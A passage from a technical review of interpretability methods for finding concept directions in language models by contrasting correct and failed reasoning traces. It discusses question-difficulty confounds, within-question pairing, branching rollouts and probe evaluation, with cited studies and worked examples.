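In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on a 3-million-parameter model they had trained to combine six numbers to reach a target. They computed directions from probe weights, from mean differences, and by optimising a vector to make a correct final answer more likely. In most parts of the model, the optimised vector was about as far from the plane spanned by the other two directions as a random vector would be. The exceptions were some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens.

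The choice of label also affected the direction. Nwadike and colleagues could label a state by the outcome of the whole trace or by whether the target was still reachable from that state. At the attention heads, the mean-difference directions for the two labels were typically about 60 degrees apart.

### Sparse vectors and sparse features

The chess method, which looked for the sparsest vector that ranked every preferred line above its subpar partner, needs some changes for language models. One possible version is

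minimise ‖v‖₁ + K Σₖ ξₖ subject to v · δₖ ≥ 1 − ξₖ and ξₖ ≥ 0 for every pair k

The 1 rules out the zero vector, and the slack ξₖ lets a mislabelled pair violate its constraint with a penalty set by K. Schut and colleagues could also compare two lines of play move by move, but two solutions don't line up token by token. The fiftieth token may be part of the set-up in one solution and part of the final calculation in another. A researcher therefore has to average over each trace or find comparable points in the two.

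If two entries both separate the pairs, this method favours the one with the larger difference, because a smaller weight on that entry satisfies the constraint. It may therefore drop the concept and keep something that occurs alongside it.

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) applies sparsity to a learned space instead of the raw activations. The method trains a network to compress activations into a few coordinates that predict which class of behaviour the model will show. It also requires that, for each pair of classes, some examples differ by a shift in only one coordinate. If the paper's assumptions hold, this recovers the true concepts, though not their order or scale. In a synthetic test with two known factors and a linear mixture, the recovered coordinates correlated at 0.99 with the true factors, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary autoencoder.

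The method needs several classes because the one-coordinate shifts between them must together cover the whole learned space. Correct and incorrect attempts are only one pair of classes, so the method could find only one coordinate. To find more, a researcher would have to divide the attempts further, for example by type of error. The central assumption that each shift changes only one coordinate is also doubtful here, since an attempt can fail in many ways.

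Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out the usual way to choose among the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each text, they take a feature's highest activation at any token. They then compute Cohen's d, which is

(mean in one group − mean in the other group) / pooled standard deviation

and keep the 100 features with the highest values. They also ranked features by AUROC and by how much more often each one fires in one group. Their groups were reasoning and non-reasoning text, but the same formulas work for correct and incorrect traces.

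This approach can miss a concept that has no feature of its own. Ma, Liang and colleagues show why with a simplified model, in which an activation consists of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with how the reasoning is expressed. In an example where both parts have a squared length of about 1, the varying part is spread at random over 100 directions, so its coefficient in each direction is typically about 0.1. An autoencoder with an ideal dictionary and an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4 shrinks every coefficient by 0.2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps 64% of its squared length, while the varying part keeps about 1%. Real autoencoders are more complicated, and they use the model only to motivate their experiments.

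Using outcome labels to select features can also make the features look better at separating outcomes than they are. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on 1,000 solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly distinct ones. The score was 0.005 for all 16,384 features and 0.79 for those that individually distinguished the groups, after these were also projected into fewer dimensions. They attribute the increase to the selection, because they chose the features and measured the separation on the same solutions. With that many features, about 164 would pass a significance test at the 1% level by chance. The chosen features therefore need to be tested on new questions.

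### How question difficulty enters the mean difference

To see what a contrast picks up, it helps to write an activation as a sum of parts:

z = z₀ + c·C + e·E + s·S + w·W + noise

Here C, E, S and W are directions for the concept, the easiness of the question, the model's confidence and the wording. The numbers c, e, s and w are the amounts of each in a particular attempt. This is a simplification, since real activations have many more parts and these may not simply add up. The mean difference is then

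v = Δc·C + Δe·E + Δs·S + Δw·W

where Δ is the average amount among correct attempts minus the average among incorrect ones. The noise averages out. Each Δ equals the covariance between that amount and the label, divided by the variance of the label, so a part disappears only if it is uncorrelated with the label.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 200 questions. It solves the 100 easy questions in 90% of attempts and the 100 hard ones in 30%.

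| | Correct attempts | Incorrect attempts | Correct–incorrect pairs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 900 | 100 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Hard questions | 300 | 700 | 3 × 7 = 21 |
| Total | 1,200 | 800 | |

Easy questions account for 75% of the correct attempts but only 12.5% of the incorrect ones. If e is 1 for an easy question and 0 for a hard one, Δe is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. The direction therefore has a large easiness component, even though e is the same for every attempt at a question and can't explain why one attempt at that question succeeded and another failed.

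Now suppose a useful idea occurs in 60% of the correct attempts and 40% of the incorrect ones on every question, so Δc is 0.2. If C and E are perpendicular and equally long, and nothing else differs, the mean difference lies 72 degrees from the concept and 18 degrees from easiness. Adding more questions of the same kind would not change these angles.

This is an across-question contrast, a comparison of correct and incorrect attempts pooled over different questions. Such contrasts are common. *COMPASS* (2026) describes one for each attention head, using the average activations on correctly and incorrectly answered problems. The baseline methods in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) use 700 correct and 700 incorrect solutions, randomly selected. Equal group sizes do not remove the problem. In the example above, about 75% of 700 randomly chosen correct attempts would still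 come from easy questions, compared with about 12.5% of 700 incorrect ones.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

A within-question contrast compares correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. For N questions that have both, the direction is

v = (1/N) Σ_q [mean(z⁺) − mean(z⁻) at question q]

Since e is the same for both groups at each question, Δe is zero, and only the 0.2 for the concept remains in the example. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) build their directions from such differences, but take their principal components instead of averaging them. They warn that principal components of the pooled activations would mostly reflect the problem's difficulty or topic.

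A researcher can also train a probe on pairs of answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) scores each pair, A and B, as w · (z_A − z_B), with no constant term. Swapping the answers only reverses the sign of the score, so the probe can't favour an answer for coming first.

The distinction matters for evaluation too. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUROC into two parts:

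pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same question. In the example, there are 1,200 × 800 = 960,000 pairs, of which only 3,000 come from the same question, so λ is about 0.3%. A score that only marks easy questions has a pooled AUROC of 0.81. Within questions it gets exactly 0.5, because all attempts at a question tie. The imbalance is typical of real data, and in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) pairs from different questions made up 99.05% of the total on average. If there is only one attempt per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC depends entirely on comparisons between questions.

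Pairing excludes questions that the model always or never solves, and a small sample excludes others by chance. If the model solves each of the 100 easy questions 90% of the time, about 35 of them would have no incorrect answer in ten random attempts. Li and colleagues discarded every problem for which eight samples did not produce both outcomes. A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts would have only an 8% chance of producing a success in eight samples. Losing such problems is a serious drawback for concept discovery because they may depend on the knowledge a researcher most wants to find.

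The remaining questions may count unequally if a researcher uses every possible pair. In the example, each hard question supplies 21 pairs and each easy one 9, so the hard questions make up 70% of the total. With ten attempts, a question supplies the most pairs, 25, when the model solves it half the time. The formula above avoids this imbalance by giving each question the same weight, but its estimate for an easy question may depend on a single incorrect attempt.

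Pairing removes only what is constant within a question. Confidence, length and strategy can vary between attempts, so Δs and Δw need not be zero. Some of the difficulty signal may remain too. If a model represents a question as hard only after it gets stuck, that representation will be more common in the failed attempts.

Pairing also doesn't guarantee that the concept remains in the contrast. In the four attempts at the counting problem, inclusion–exclusion was as common among the incorrect attempts as among the correct ones, so it would cancel out too.

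### Which tokens to read

The activation at a token depends only on the prompt and the text up to that token, so identical text gives identical activations, apart from rounding errors. All attempts at a question share the same prompt, so a within-question contrast at the last token of the prompt is zero, whatever happens afterwards. An across-question contrast at that token can only reflect differences between the questions. If two attempts open with the same words, their activations are also the same until the first token at which the texts differ.

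A within-question contrast must therefore come from tokens that the model generated. If the average also includes the prompt, the question can still affect the contrast. The prompt makes up a larger share of the average for a short attempt than for a long one, so its contribution doesn't cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two common ways to get a single activation from a response, which are to take the last token's activation or to average over all the tokens. The last token comes after the whole solution, but its activation may reflect whether the solution reached a proper ending. In Nagilla and colleagues' data, 99% of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. An average includes more of the reasoning, but also all of its wording. Li and colleagues take one average over all tokens in the correct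 traces and another over all tokens in the incorrect ones, which gives longer traces more weight.

Reading activations early in the answer doesn't avoid the wording problem. At the first generated token, attempts at the same question can differ only in which token the model sampled. In *COMPASS*, correct answers tended to begin with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign, which often opens a formula. A contrast at that position could mostly reflect the difference between those two tokens.

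Who wrote a solution can also affect the contrast. For one model, *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* added 200 incorrect answers constructed with GPT-5, so a direction built from them could partly separate GPT-5's style from the model's own.

### Splitting the data by question

Researchers test a direction by building it from some of the data and evaluating it on the rest. If each question has several attempts, splitting the attempts at random puts some from the same question in both parts. A probe with thousands of weights can then learn to identify individual questions and predict the usual outcome for each. In the example, such a probe would be right for 90% of the attempts at easy questions and 70% of those at hard ones, or 80% overall, even if it had learned nothing that applies to new questions.

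A probe could also do well on a within-question test by learning specific wrong answers. Suppose several failed attempts at the counting problem give the answer 31, and some of them are in the training data. The probe could learn to associate 31 with failure and then correctly rank the remaining attempts at that problem, even though 31 may be the right answer to a different problem.

All attempts at a question belong on the same side of the train-test split. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) follow this rule in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* and report that overlap between questions can inflate results. Kirin found that random splits had inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

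The rule also applies to choices such as which layer to read. Ribeiro and colleagues divide the programming tasks into three groups and use one to build the direction, another to choose the layer and the last for the final test. Margins of error should also come from resampling whole questions, as Kirin's do. Attempts at the same question are not independent, so 2,000 attempts at 200 questions provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 2,000 questions.

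## Correct and failed branches from a shared prefix

Two attempts at the same question may have little else in common. In the counting problem, one attempt uses inclusion–exclusion and another counts last digits, so a contrast between them mixes the choice of method with everything that follows from it. The chess study avoided this because both lines of play started from the same position. The closest equivalent for a language model is to stop a solution partway, sample several continuations, check whether each one succeeds, and compare their activations after the split. The problem and the text up to the split are the prefix, and each continuation is a branch.

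Suppose the model has written that 49 of the integers are divisible by 2 and 19 by 5. One branch continues with "9 are divisible by both, so 49 + 19 − 9 = 59" and reaches the correct answer, 40. Another continues with "99 − 49 − 19 = 31" and stops there. Both branches start with the same method, wording and intermediate results. They differ in whether they correct for the overlap, which is the central idea of inclusion–exclusion. Solutions that count last digits no longer affect the contrast, because none of them starts this way.

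Much of the information about an outcome is present early in a trace. Branches from a shared prefix have this information in common, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that read only the activation at the first step predicted the trace's success with an AUROC of 0.787, which was 98% of the score for the full trace.

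### Continuation value

The continuation value of a prefix s is the probability that a continuation sampled from it ends in a correct answer. To estimate it, a researcher samples K continuations, runs each of these rollouts to its end and computes

V̂(s) = (number of correct rollouts) / K

If the true value is V, the standard error of this estimate is √(V(1 − V)/K). When V is 0.5, the error is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.05 with 100.

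Continuation value resembles AlphaZero's value estimate. AlphaZero's network computes its estimate in a single pass, but a language model has to write out every rollout. Continuation value also depends on the sampling settings, the token limit and the verifier.

Each possible next step a extends the prefix to a longer one, which has a value of its own. The value of the original prefix is the average of these, weighted by how likely each step is:

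V(s) = Σ P(a | s) · V(s followed by a)

In the counting problem, suppose the model corrects for the overlap 60% of the time, and the value after that step is 0.95. The other 40% of the time it doesn't, and the value is 0.1 rather than 0 because it occasionally corrects the mistake later. The value of the prefix is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. This is a good place to split because the two steps have very different values. Where all the likely next steps have similar values, whatever separates the correct branches from the failed ones happens later.

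In some artificial tasks, a program can work out exactly whether a solution is still possible after a given step. In Nwadike and colleagues' number puzzles, for instance, a model has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. Multiplying 10 by 50 keeps the target reachable, because 500 − 75 = 425. This label has no sampling noise, but it differs from continuation value, because a solution may still be possible even if the model almost never finds it.

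### Comparing activations after the split

All branches have the same activation at the last token of the prefix, since identical text gives identical activations. That activation sets the odds of each branch, but a random draw decides which one the model takes. Comparing branches can therefore show how a language model represents the path it is on, but not why it took that path. In AlphaZero, by contrast, the network's own estimates led the search to prefer one line of play to another.

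As with whole attempts, two branches first differ at a sampled token, so their activations there mostly reflect two different words. Activations read later are more likely to reflect where the step leads, but by then the texts differ in more ways.

Like whole solutions, freely sampled branches don't line up token by token. Program pairs that differ by a single fault largely avoid this problem.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, dealt with this by averaging the activations over a whole step. They generated solutions to 200 mathematics problems with Qwen3 models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and treated each blank line as the end of a step. They then selected the fifth of the steps where the model was least certain of the first token. At each of these points they sampled 32 alternative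 next steps, and another language model judged whether each one made progress. For each step a that did, they computed

δₐ = z̄ₐ − mean of z̄ over the steps from the same prefix that made no progress

where z̄ is the average activation over a step's tokens.

To use these directions on new problems, Zhang and colleagues grouped prefixes with similar activations and kept a separate set of directions for each group. Whenever the model was uncertain during a new solution, they found the closest group and added one of that group's directions to the activations. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 25 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in four attempts, up from 21. Across nine benchmarks, performance fell most when they stopped matching directions to the current prefix. The most useful direction therefore seems to depend on where the model is in a solution, which suggests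 that a single average of correct minus failed branches would lose information.

The study's labels came from a judge, not from outcomes. A step that looks like progress may still lead to a wrong answer, and a judge may favour steps that merely sound purposeful. The study supports the general design, but it doesn't show that outcome labels would produce equally good directions.

Another way to reduce the influence of individual words is to average over many positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) sorts the activations within a single trace into a "recovering" and a "failed" group and subtracts one average from the other. Each group includes many different tokens, so the effects of individual tokens partly cancel. With branches, averaging over many prefixes from different questions can have a similar effect. The numbers 9, 59 and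 31 matter only in the counting problem, but neglecting an overlap could come up in many others. But averaging would also preserve any wording that usually accompanies the better step.

### How noisy outcomes mislabel branches

An outcome label comes from a single rollout, so it can rank two branches in the wrong order. Suppose the first steps of two branches have values (probabilities of eventual success) of 0.6 and 0.4, and a researcher samples one rollout from each. The better branch succeeds and the worse one fails with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Only these mixed pairs provide a contrast, and 31% of them (0.16/0.52) have the wrong order. The error rate falls quickly as the gap between the values grows.

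| Values of the two branches | Pairs with one success and one failure | Mixed pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 52% | 31% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 58% | 16% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 68% | 6% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% | 1% |

For activations read during the first step, these errors are random, so over many pairs they only shorten the average difference. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, the average difference keeps (0.36 − 0.16)/0.52, or 38%, of its length.

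A researcher can estimate the value of each branch's first step and keep only pairs with a large gap, much as Schut and colleagues filtered out near-equal lines. This also prevents later mistakes from determining the label. In the counting problem, one rollout may correct for the overlap and then get the subtraction wrong, but most rollouts from that step succeed, so the step still has a high value.

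The filter works well only with enough rollouts. With 8 rollouts per branch, branches with true values of 0.6 and 0.4 are ranked in the wrong order in 17% of the pairs that don't tie. With 32 rollouts, the figure is about 4%. With 8 rollouts, keeping only pairs whose estimates differ by at least 0.5 retains 98% of pairs with true values of 0.9 and 0.1, but also 8% of pairs in which both values are 0.5. If 5 of every 100 pairs have values of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 95 have two values of 0.5, about 5 real gaps and 7 spurious ones pass. Running fresh rollouts for the pairs that pass would identify most of the spurious ones.

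Small samples can also make a recoverable prefix look unrecoverable. If the prefix has a value of 0.3, all 8 rollouts fail with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%. With 16 rollouts, the probability that all of them fail drops to about 0.3%.

Even an accurate filter doesn't fully reproduce the chess labels. AlphaZero chose the lines it preferred, but a language model may take the better branch in only one sample out of twenty. Contrasting branches by value then identifies what works, which may differ from what the model usually does.

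### Finding where solutions split

Most of the thousands of tokens in a long solution make little difference to the answer. Resampling from every position is the most thorough way to find the ones that do. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) counts a token as a fork if replacing it with an alternative changes the distribution of final answers by at least a set amount.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, generating 1.77 billion tokens, or about 9 million per question for each model. Most of the apparent fluctuation from one position to the next was sampling noise, which shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. With 1,000 samples at each token, the answer probabilities barely changed over long stretches and then shifted abruptly at a few forks,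 sometimes within a single token.

Changepoint detection uses this pattern by dividing the solution into segments wherever the answer probabilities seem to jump, then pooling samples from neighbouring positions within each segment. With 30 samples at every fourth token, pooling was as good as having 3.3 times as many samples. But at the largest forks, where at least 20% of the probability moved from some answers to others, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Wider spacing required fewer samples but blurred the forks, and spacing of 16 tokens or more largely missed them. A contrast between correct and failed branches would depend on these large forks, excluding any that only move probability from one wrong answer to another.

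When a solution is known to be wrong, researchers can search for the sentence where it went wrong. *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling* (Merck, 2025) assumes that the chance of success drops once, at a single sentence, and is constant before and after the drop. After each rollout, the algorithm updates its estimate of where the drop occurs and samples next from the sentence expected to be most informative. It needs about 100 rollouts for a whole trace, compared with 100 per sentence for an exhaustive search.

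In the clearest of Merck's ten examples, a model was counting the numbers with a 4 in the units place and had reached the last group, 481 to 488. It wrote that the units digits ran from 1 to 8, so 4 was not among them. The algorithm picked out this sentence. However, Merck developed the algorithm on this same problem and reports weaker detections on some of the other examples. The method also assumes exactly one drop, so it can report a changepoint in a trace that has none.

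Methods that need less computation start from the model's uncertainty about the next token. This is often measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, point out that entropy can be high when the model is only choosing between near-synonyms such as "company" and "company's". They therefore use entropy only to select candidate positions. At each one, they substitute other likely tokens, sample several continuations from each, and count the position as a fork if enough of the final answers change.

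Pang and colleagues applied this test to models that had to decide whether two numbers in financial documents referred to the same fact. When a model had learned from human explanations before reinforcement learning, its most common forks included "different", "not" and "annual". In models trained in other ways, the forks were more often connecting words such as "but", "if" and "because". Pang and colleagues take this as evidence that the human explanations taught the model to focus on the task. But in a yes-or-no task, "different" may just be the model's answer, so changing it would change the answer without showing how the model reached it.

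In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities to find forks in mathematics solutions. They picked the least confident position in the first 2,048 tokens of a solution and sampled 32 continuations from there. The selected tokens were mostly variables, operators and digits, and 83% of them fell in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. They don't report the share for random positions, so it is hard to tell whether 83% is high.

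Their formula also seems to select the wrong positions. It averages the logarithms of the ten highest token probabilities and takes the position where this average is lowest. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an average of −0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give −2.31. As printed, the formula therefore favours positions where the model is nearly certain. In a test with one model on AIME 2024, Al-Khalili and colleagues reached 86.0% accuracy whether they chose positions with the lowest average, the highest average or the highest entropy, so their results provide little evidence that the selected tokens are turning points.

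Branches can also split just after the model proposes an answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) selects wrong proposals on problems where the model has also proposed the right answer, either in the same rollout or in another. It then compares steered and unsteered continuations from the same prefix with the same random seed. A correct answer in another rollout shows that the model can solve the problem, but measuring how often it recovers from a wrong proposal requires rollouts from the prefix that ends with that proposal.

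### Failures with a point of no return

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used rollouts on a much larger scale to find out when failed solutions become unrecoverable. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They divided each incorrect trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran 8 or 16 rollouts from the start and from about 60% of the steps. From these estimates they computed the best reachable value at step t, which is the highest continuation value at that step or any later one in the trace:

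V*ₜ = max V_u over all steps u ≥ t

A trace counts as unrecoverable from the step where V* falls to 0.1 or below. If V* is already that low before any reasoning, Subhnil and colleagues call the failure a capability gap. If V* stays above 0.1 to the end, the trace is a near miss, and another attempt from any point might well succeed. In the remaining traces, V* starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through, and the step where this happens is a point of no return.

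They then trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a trace's final answer was correct. A failed trace counts as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct. For each model, the shares below add up to 100% of its failures.

| Type of failure | Share of failures, 4B | Share of failures, 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B | Missed by the probe, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
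| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Point of no return | 39% | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The boundaries between these types are not exact. With 8 rollouts, a value of 0.1 or below means every rollout failed, while with 16 it allows one success. Subhnil and colleagues made a smaller set of estimates with half as many rollouts. Of the 815 traces with a point of no return in that set, 84 had a different type in the main set. Rollouts were limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000, so some problems that need long solutions may look like capability gaps.

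More than half of the failures were capability gaps, which are of little use for comparing branches because almost every branch fails. Traces with a point of no return seem more suitable, but their continuation value was usually already low just before that point. If that value is 0.15, at most a sixth of the sampled next steps can have a value of 0.9, since 0.15/0.9 = 1/6. A researcher would have to sample many next steps to find the successful branches.

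The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The activations therefore added some information, but the gain in AUROC was smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as a meaningful improvement. After they removed the effects of trace length, difficulty and three other properties of the problem and answer, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model.

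As the table shows, the 8B probe missed far more traces with a point of no return than near misses. Differences in length, difficulty, answer position or the initial chance of success might explain part of this gap. Controlling for all four still left a gap of 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model, but only 3.7 for the 4B model. This may be because a model past the point of no return has often settled on a wrong answer, whereas in a near miss the outcome is still open. Subhnil and colleagues didn't measure which failures the text classifier missed, so the same pattern might be present in the wording.

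A probe trained differently reversed this order. It read the same activations, but for incorrect traces it learned to predict the share of successful rollouts at each step instead of the final label. With the 8B model, the original probe scored a random trace with a point of no return above a random near miss 76% of the time. The new probe did so 40% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the new labels caused the reversal, since near misses by definition have a higher rollout success rate at the end. They can't be certain, because the probes also differed in attention pattern, weighting and training schedule. Either way, the same activations can support both orderings, so a probe's ranking of failures is not evidence of how the model itself distinguishes them.

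Separating capability gaps from traces with a point of no return was harder. For the 8B model, a classifier on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 of the best classifier that didn't use activations. It reached 0.72 with features from a transcoder, a network that approximates one part of a layer using a large set of sparse features. There are many more of these features than raw activations, and Subhnil and colleagues didn't test an equal number of random features, so sparsity may not explain the improvement.

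None of the individual probes located the point of no return better than a rule that used only the length of the trace and always predicted a step at the same fraction of the way through. The rule works fairly well because points of no return tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through a trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. With the 4B model, a probe trained specifically for this task came within two steps of the right one in 46.3% of traces, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and it scored lower than the rule in all ten training runs. With the 8B model, a probe trained on rollout success rates scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

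These results don't prove that the activations lack the information. When Subhnil and colleagues averaged the predictions of five 4B probes, the average beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training schemes. The target steps came from only 4 to 16 rollouts per prefix, which limits how accurate any prediction could appear. A coding error also made them read the activations up to 512 tokens too early. In about half of the traces, the reading intended for the final step came from an earlier step.

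Rollouts therefore remain the more dependable way to choose where to split a failed solution. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that checked every second step and then narrowed the interval where recovery became impossible. It came within two steps of the target in 80.4% of traces, using an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. But the search used the same estimates that had defined the target, so it would probably be less accurate with fresh rollouts.

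## Question difficulty as a rival explanation

Branches from a shared prefix all belong to the same question, but many published contrasts pool attempts at different questions. A model fails hard questions more often than easy ones, so if its activations also encode difficulty, these contrasts may yield a direction for difficulty instead of the intended concept. This is mostly what happened in the example of 100 easy and 100 hard questions.

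If difficulty means how often the model itself fails a question, the first premise is true by definition, but the second needs evidence. Even if both are true, they show only that difficulty could explain a contrast, because the contrast may also contain a concept.

Question difficulty could account for much of a probe's success at predicting whether an answer is correct. Bulut took 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 91,573 problems, and scored each solution by how often the model's other solutions to the same problem were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution. The score uses nothing from the solution being judged, yet it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873. On 64 graduate-level science questions that a different model attempted 256 times each, the AUROC was 0.917. Bulut reports that published probes on activations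 have reached between 0.79 and 0.95, so a score in that range doesn't by itself show that a probe has detected anything about the attempt.

### Difficulty for people and for the model

Students and language models don't always find the same questions hard. A contrast between a model's correct and incorrect attempts depends on the model's own failures, so how hard a question is for students affects the contrast only to the extent that it matches how hard the question is for the model.

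Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings from activations at the end of the prompt. They scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of difficulty matches the actual order and 0 if the two are unrelated. The best probe reached 0.88 on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, with ratings based on students' results. It reached 0.81 on programming contest problems, also with human ratings, but only 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with ratings based on language models' results. They conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for models. But the problems differed as well as the ratings, and grade-school problems may vary less in difficulty.

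Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, measured how difficult the same AMC problems were for humans and for models. They used students' results for human difficulty. For model difficulty, they sampled several answers to each problem and computed the share that were correct. They also trained a classifier on the words of the problem alone. One of their models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, has three settings for how much it reasons before it answers.

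| Rank correlation with | Predicted from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty | Words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate | Activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate | Words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The activations contain information about how difficult a question is for humans and for the model, and more of it than a simple classifier can extract from the words alone. Human difficulty is easier to predict from the activations however much the model reasons, while the model's own success becomes harder to predict as it reasons more. On a wider set of mathematics problems, moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but a linear probe's AUROC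 for predicting success fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning changes how the model represents difficulty. The table is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the success rate itself became harder to predict. As reasoning increased, the correlation with the success rate fell by 0.18 for the activations and by 0.17 for the words of the problems, which had not changed. Perhaps this happened because the model solved most problems nearly every time and each success rate was estimated from only five answers. With more reasoning, more of the outcome is also decided after the prompt.

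As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more, the correlation between human difficulty and the probe's predictions of the model's success also weakened, from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Researchers who want to remove difficulty for the model from a contrast therefore can't rely on human measures such as competition levels or students' scores, especially with models that reason at length.

### Predicting success from the question alone

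A probe that reads only the prompt's last token has no information about any particular attempt, so any success in predicting outcomes supports the objection's second premise.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested such probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions and took the difference in mean activations between the questions it got right and those it got wrong. They then used this direction, without retraining, to predict success on five other sets of questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a separate model's numerical summary of each question's text. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

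| Questions | Direction from activations | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier did about as well as the direction on trivia but mostly worse elsewhere, so the activations seem to contain something more general than the topics on which a model tends to fail. However, the direction was close to useless on GSM8K, even with more training data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent success at recalling facts and success at mathematical reasoning differently. Simple arithmetic is an exception, perhaps because "What is 5 plus 2?" takes a single step, while a GSM8K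 problem takes several.

A direction computed from one of the smaller sets usually predicted success on that set but not always on others, and most of these directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. Difficulty thus doesn't appear to be a single quantity that a researcher could measure once and subtract on every benchmark. A contrast built on one benchmark may reflect whatever makes that benchmark's questions hard.

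How much the activations add to the text also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with several classifiers that used only features of the question. One of these classifiers included a rough difficulty category. On Kazei's own set of factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B's activations improved accuracy in predicting whether the model would answer correctly by about 3 percentage points or less. On two other sets, Llama 3.2 3B's activations improved it by 21 to 25 points. Llama's activations therefore contain a good deal of information about what the model knows that these classifiers couldn't get from the question. But this information is the same for every attempt at a question, so it still counts as difficulty in the sense that matters here.

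Question-only probes work for programs too. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a probe on a 3-billion-parameter coding model predicted with an AUROC of 0.91 whether any of five programs would pass. A classifier trained on the words of the problem reached 0.86. For another model, the word classifier did slightly better than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a similar probe for whether a model's first program passes its unit tests. Prompt length alone predicted this better than chance, so the study removed the linear effect of length from every entry of the activations. All other sources of difficulty remained, and a within-question test was impossible because there was only one program per task.

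### Steering and erasing difficulty

Three studies tried to find out whether a model uses the difficulty that a probe can read from its activations, with conflicting results.

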